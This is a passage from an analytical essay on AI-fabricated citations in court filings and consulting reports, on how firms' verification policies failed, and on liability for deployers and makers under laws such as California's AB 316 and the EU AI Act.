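The models cost almost nothing to run. Demir paid 66 cents per 1,000 questions for the most expensive one, though the questions came with candidate answers, so no model had to find and read a decision. The time of the person who looks into each warning costs more.

Suppose 100 briefs cite 20 cases each, and each brief misuses one. Reading all 2,000 cases at $50 each would cost $100,000. If Claude Code performed as it did in the Princeton test, it would catch 63 of the 100 errors and raise about 120 false alarms. A lawyer could read the roughly 185 flagged cases for $9,250. That is about $150 for each error found, compared with $1,000 for reading everything, but 37 errors would remain.

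This tradeoff is bad for the signer, whom judges hold responsible for those 37. It makes more sense for opponents and courts, who have no duty to read everything and now often read nothing. The Princeton researchers suggest that law clerks could use such tools to screen filings. Their system found more than ten citation mistakes that people had made in the original briefs, years before ChatGPT. A court that looked up every citation on the day of filing would catch nearly all the invented cases, and the work involved would hardly depend on how many lawyers are careless.

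### Error rates, then and now

Judges and scholars still quote error rates of 17% to 33% for Westlaw and Lexis tools, but those rates come from tests run in 2024. The rate of at least 58% that Demir cites for general chatbots comes from another early study. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit judges knew of no newer independent figures for the legal tools. All these error rates are too old to use in choosing a tool today.

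The Ninth Circuit judges also objected to some vendors' definition of a hallucination, which covers only nonexistent sources. By that definition, a tool that answered every question by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. The legal tools' most common errors in 2024 fell outside it, such as misunderstanding a decision or presenting a losing party's argument as the court's view. Lawyers still file documents containing such errors. Demir describes a federal ruling from October 2026 about someone who admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

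The data on fabrication cover a longer period. The Princeton researchers gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.2% in the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, and 6.6% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation is equally likely to be false, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. The tests ended a year ago and counted only nonexistent cases and wrong names as false.

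### From fabrication to misrepresentation

Almost everything courts have done since *Mata* makes it riskier to cite invented cases. Opponents now have a reason to look cases up, the new certification rules mostly concern whether authorities exist, and software finds nearly all the fakes. All of this is less effective against real cases cited for propositions they do not support.

Oregon's schedule sets a fine of $500 for an invented case and $1,000 for a false statement of law. If someone notices nine in ten invented cases but only one in ten misstatements (both rates are hypothetical), the expected fine is $450 for an invented case and $100 for a misstatement. The fine for a misstatement would have to be $4,500 to deter equally. Few judges would want to impose that, because some of these errors are hard to tell from poor legal reasoning, as the Ninth Circuit judges admitted.

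The lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* replaced their cases and turned one kind of error into the other. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to replace a citation that failed a lookup may do the same without meaning to, since the models in Demir's test often chose the nearest real authority when the right one was missing. The new citation would pass the lookup even though it was the wrong authority.

It is uncertain whether such a shift is under way. The 42% of matters on Charlotin's list that involve a misused real authority is a total for all years, so it does not show a trend. Even a rising share could mean only that judges are reading more of the cases. But the direction of the incentive is clear, and courts could weaken it by requiring lawyers to quote the sentence they rely on for each important point and give its page. A text search would then expose an invented quotation, and the judge would need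 to read one paragraph instead of a whole decision. A lawyer could still quote a sentence out of context, but she would have had to open the case to find it.

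## What carries over to organisations that deploy AI

A law firm could require its lawyers to quote the sentence they rely on, even if no court demands it. Firms control much that judges cannot, since they choose the software, train the staff and decide who reads a draft. Other deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work or services, have the same control.

Restrepo and colleagues argue that a partner who lets staff use AI tools risks breaching the duty to supervise unless the partner makes sure that staff verify the output and understand that the tools can fabricate material. The duty requires only reasonable efforts, so a firm can meet it and still file invented cases, which is roughly what two large firms did.

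### Morgan & Morgan

Rudwin Ayala, who filed the invented cases in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, had 15 years' experience as a litigator. About two months earlier, Morgan & Morgan had given its lawyers the in-house AI tool he used, along with training. Ayala had never before asked AI to add case law to a motion. T. Michael Morgan, who headed Ayala's practice group, told the court on the firm's behalf that Ayala had mistakenly thought the tool could research and draft briefs by itself (*Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, 2025).

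Neither Morgan nor the local counsel saw the motion before Ayala filed it with their names on it. Morgan said this was normal, because Ayala was the lead lawyer and nobody had ever raised a concern about his work. He also argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen such a lapse from someone so experienced. Judge Rankin thought a reader would have noticed something odd, even without knowing about the AI. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming, he noted that the citations to the fake cases had no page references and gave only a year where the format calls for a full date.

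Rankin fined the three lawyers but not the firm, although Rule 11 normally makes a firm share responsibility. He spared the firm because it had trained its staff not to use the tool as Ayala had. It had also added a box that users must click to acknowledge that they have to verify the output, and Rankin said he would probably have ordered something similar. Despite the apparently strict rule, the outcome for the firm therefore depended on whether it had a policy. This gives other firms a reason to adopt training and click boxes, even if lawyers ignore them.

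### Sullivan & Cromwell

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm that advises OpenAI on deploying AI safely, had stricter rules. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company tied to forced-labour scam compounds in Cambodia. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner pointed out errors in the motion the following week, and on 18 April the Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge to apologise.

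In that letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explained that its lawyers get access to generative AI only after completing two training modules, and that the firm tracks completion. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every AI-supplied citation independently. The lawyers who prepared the motion had not followed these rules. The firm's separate citation review, which covered all its filings, also missed the false citations, along with mistakes people had made by hand.

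The letter listed roughly 40 corrections to the motion and other papers. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* (2026) describes wrong volume numbers, wrong page numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. It estimates that the errors delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks as they tried to trace billions of dollars for the scam's victims.

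### Why the policies failed

Above the Law blames the way AI changes the order of work. When software does the early steps, the person who joins later sees a draft that already looks finished and edits it more lightly. This is plausible and would explain why both the drafting and the citation review failed. But Dietderich did not say who had done what, so nobody outside the firm can tell whether this happened in this case.

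Scale probably matters too, because in a large organisation a policy can change what nearly everyone does and still fail publicly several times a year. If a firm prepares 5,000 filings a year with AI and its lawyers follow the verification policy 99% of the time, fifty filings go out unchecked. If one draft in five contains a false citation, ten filings with false citations reach the courts. Butler Snow's policy seems to have worked about this well, since the audit after *Johnson v. Dunn* found no other fabrications.

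Firms also tend to keep the wrong records. Sullivan & Cromwell could show the judge which lawyers had finished their training, but Dietderich described no record of who had checked which citation. Staff may reasonably doubt that anyone will look into whether they checked. The law professors Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, call this a credibility problem and illustrate it with a brokerage that records its dealers' telephone calls. A dealer may not know whether a particular call is recorded and may doubt that anyone will listen to it if it is.

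Judges still order firms to write policies. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine told a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Such an order would achieve more if it required procedures that produce something a colleague can inspect. One Texas lawyer wants a highlighted printout of every cited case, so he can see within a minute if one is missing. If a firm only tells its lawyers to verify citations, or bans AI, a colleague has nothing similar to check.

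### Air Canada's chatbot

Restrepo and colleagues imagine a law firm whose chatbot gives a client the wrong deadline for suing, so the client misses the real one. Air Canada has already faced a similar case. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Another page of the website said he could not, and the airline refused to pay.

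*Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that in February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, awarded the man $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission".

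The ruling rests on fault. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that he had relied on it and lost money. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, considers the decision a small step beyond earlier law, which already held people liable for automated tools they had programmed in advance.

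Nobody at Air Canada could have read each chatbot answer before the customer did, as a lawyer can read a brief before filing it. Negligence therefore has to depend on whether the airline took reasonable care with the system, for example by testing its answers against its own fare rules. Moffatt had unusually good evidence, because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the airline's website contained the correct one. A customer who relied on a spoken answer from an AI phone agent would have found the error much harder to prove.

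### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte's errors in Australia look more like those in a legal brief. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. The report, delivered in July 2025, cited research papers that do not exist and attributed invented words to a federal court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). Emails released by the department show that a journalist contacted it after a welfare academic had raised concerns about a significant number of errors.

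In a letter to the finance department that September, Deloitte (2025) described how this had happened. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the footnotes. Asking a chatbot to complete a citation can lead it to fill any gap with something plausible, although the task seems like one of the safest to give it because the sources should already be in the list. The sources that the newspaper queried included two 2021 books with very similar titles, credited to the same author and publisher. David Bernstein's fake cases in Oregon had a similar origin, since he had only asked Copilot to improve his writing.

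Deloitte wrote that everyone on the team had received training, including on the need to check output against the sources, and that a review had caught some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, its chief executive apologised to the employment department in a second letter, which accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to other deployers because a firm needs a better review if a proper one missed the errors, but a way to notice skipped reviews if staff didn't do one.

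Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or 22%, according to CFO Dive. The department kept the substance of the report and published a corrected version. No individual has faced anything like the publicity that sanctioned lawyers get. The government blacked out the signing partner's name when it released the September letter.

### The same error elsewhere

The refund did not end the problem, even at Deloitte. In November 2025 Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, described a health-care report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to studies that do not exist. In 2026 reporters raised similar complaints about other large firms:

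- In June, Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, wrote about an investigation that had found many AI errors in a KPMG paper promoting AI.
- In August, TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reported fabricated citations and footnotes in several PwC reports from 2024 to 2026.
- In November, Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported that critics had counted as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies in a single paper.

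All these firms sell advice on using AI. Gaetano (2026) concludes in *False info, real problems* that even the world's largest accounting firms have not solved the problem.

Governments have made the same mistake in their own documents. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or semi-official papers. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found nonexistent citations behind a US health department policy on teenage pregnancy. The judge had a reason to look up the sources because somebody had sued. The consulting firms' errors came out because academics and reporters took an interest, but most reports that clients leave unread will never get that attention.

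### Laws that apply to deployers

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the defence the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Judges had already refused to accept this kind of excuse from lawyers. A company can still raise other defences, such as that it could not have foreseen the harm, that the AI did not cause it, or that somebody else shares the blame. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue, so a customer in Moffatt's position would still have to prove negligence or some other existing claim.

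The European Union's AI Act goes further by setting out in advance what deployers must do. Its main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. Deployers must follow the maker's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. They must also tell people when they use such a system to make decisions about them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

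A narrower duty still applies from its original date of 2 August 2026. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption resembles the certificates that courts have begun to require, except that nobody has to sign anything. Deloitte said it had reviewed its AI output, so a similar report published in Europe might not need a disclosure.

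### When looking for errors costs more than ignoring them

Many companies would rather not keep logs, because people who sue them can demand to see the logs. Jennifer Arlen analysed this kind of incentive in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). If the law holds a company strictly responsible for its employees' wrongs, monitoring employees deters some wrongs, which saves the company money, but makes the remaining ones more likely to come to light, which costs it money. When the second effect is larger, the company does better by not monitoring.

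Suppose, using made-up figures, that a consulting firm publishes 50 AI-assisted reports a year that contain invented sources. Outsiders discover one in ten, and each discovery costs the firm $20,000. The firm could pay $30,000 a year to audit its published reports. Staff who knew about the audits would take more care, cutting the number of bad reports to 20. But each audit would leave a file of its findings, which a client's lawyer could demand or an unhappy employee could leak, so the chance that outsiders discover any one bad report would rise to 40%.

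| | No audit | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with invented sources | 50 | 20 |
| Chance that each comes to light | 10% | 40% |
| Reports that come to light | 5 | 8 |
| Loss at $20,000 each | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $0 | $30,000 |
| **Total cost to the firm** | **$100,000** | **$190,000** |

The audit removes 30 bad reports but leaves the firm $90,000 worse off, so the firm skips it. Raising the penalty increases the loss from auditing. At $40,000 for each discovery, the firm would lose $200,000 without the audit and $350,000 with it.

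Arlen and Kraakman propose making the penalty depend on whether the company monitored. If each discovered error costs a firm $40,000 when it does not audit and $20,000 when it does, its total cost is $190,000 with auditing and $200,000 without, so it audits. A discount for lawyers who report their own errors works the same way. Arlen and Kraakman insist that a company with a good programme should still pay a substantial penalty, because otherwise it would stop caring about the errors that get through. By that standard, sparing Morgan & Morgan altogether was too generous, although the firm did pay its opponents' fees. The approach works only if judges can tell a real audit from a token one.

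The perverse effect applies to only some kinds of checking. Arlen and Kraakman separate measures that prevent a wrong from those that raise the chance of catching one afterwards. Strict responsibility encourages looking up a citation before filing, which is prevention, because a corrected draft leaves nothing for an opponent to find. Searching last year's briefs is different, because the firm may find fakes that nobody else has noticed. That may be why the best-known audit, Butler Snow's, came only after a judge had caught the firm. Arlen and Kraakman's analysis mainly concerns deliberate wrongdoing, but they say its basic structure also holds for accidents under strict liability.

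Harsh penalties on a whole organisation may also discourage monitoring, especially in professional firms, as Hamdani and Klement argue with the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in mind. *Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 2012) concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires penalties for both the company and the individuals. Courts can already penalise both law firms and lawyers under Rule 11, though they have mostly fined the lawyers. The consulting firms' clients have instead taken money back from the firms, whose staff stayed anonymous.

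### Why court filings are easy to police

Courts have caught more than two thousand AI errors with no inspectors and no special budget. This was possible because litigation has four features that most uses of AI lack. Somebody signs each filing. Anyone with a database can check whether a cited case exists. Opponents gain by finding fakes, though they sometimes miss them. The filing and the ruling are usually public, which allowed Charlotin to compile his list.

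An insurer that uses AI to decide claims makes a useful comparison, because its errors can do far more harm than a fake citation.

| | Court filing | Consulting report | Insurer's refusal of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signer | Yes, with a licence to lose | Usually only the firm | Often only the company |
| Checkable output | Existence in a minute, support by reading | Same as a court filing | Requires medical records and expert judgment |
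| Motivated opponent | Usually | Rarely | Yes, but ill and often without help |
| Public record | Yes | Sometimes | No |

The insurer's decisions are the hardest to check. A refusal for lack of medical need is more like a misrepresented court case than an invented one, because two competent doctors may disagree about it. The patient has a strong reason to object but may not know that software was involved. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023, families allege that the insurer relied on an algorithm to cut off nursing care. They say that patients won more than 90% of appeals against such refusals, but that only about one policyholder in 500 appealed. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025 the judge let the families' contract claims go ahead.

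Applying the calculation for an unread brief to an insurer shows how much the missing features matter. Suppose that an insurer's software recommends refusing claims, that having a person check each refusal costs $50, that one refusal in 20 is wrong, and that the average claim is worth $2,000. Checking also means paying the valid claims it uncovers, which adds an average of $100 per refusal and brings the full cost to $150. If only one wrong refusal in 100 leads to a successful challenge, the insurer saves money by not checking unless each successful challenge costs it more than $300,000. The equivalent figure for the lawyer with 20 citations was $10,000. A fake case also saved her only time, whereas the insurer keeps the money whenever its software wrongly refuses a claim.

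Regulators would therefore do better to supply the missing features than to copy larger penalties from the courts. A regulator could check a random sample of refusals, and if that raised the chance of discovery to one in ten, the necessary loss would fall to $30,000. It could also require a named doctor to sign each refusal, and publish how often each insurer's refusals turn out to be wrong. Unlike a court, the insurer already holds every decision in one database and could measure its own error rate within weeks. By Arlen's reasoning, it has little incentive to do so until a regulator asks. The AI Act may not help, because its list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not the handling of private claims.

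### The company that built the AI

So far, the makers of AI tools have paid for almost none of these errors. Judges sanction the person who filed, even when the false citation came from a legal publisher's tool. Makers usually limit their liability by contract and warn users to verify the output. Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have no settled doctrine of product liability for failures in AI legal research. But they suggest such suits could become viable, citing *Nazario v. ByteDance*, in which a New York court declined at an early stage to dismiss claims about the design of a social media algorithm.

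People harmed by a chatbot's false statements have had little success suing its maker. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company, partly because its warnings and the journalist's own doubts meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago over court filings. It alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised law without a licence by helping a woman who had no lawyer file baseless papers, which the insurer then had to pay to answer.

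The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make some claims against makers easier. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract. A deployer takes on the maker's responsibility if it sells the product under its own name or substantially modifies it.

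However, the directive would not have helped most of the people in these cases. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. Moffatt's fare, Deloitte's refund and a lawyer's fine fall outside it. It may be more useful to a patient whose health suffers because faulty software led an insurer to refuse treatment, though the patient would still have to link the injury to a defect.

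The maker and the deployer can each prevent errors that the other cannot. A maker can lower the error rate for every user or add a step that looks up each citation. Only the deployer knows what a particular answer is for and whether anyone will read it first. If makers paid for all the losses, lawyers would have less reason to check the cases. If makers paid for none, only customers' complaints would push them towards safer products, and customers who never check won't notice errors to complain about. California's law leaves room to divide liability between makers and deployers, because it covers both developers and users of AI and lets each argue that the other was at fault.

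A court dividing blame would need to know which products fail and how often, but sanctions records seldom identify the tool. That would begin to change if more judges copied the order in *LNU v. Blanche*, which requires the firm to name any AI tool it uses.
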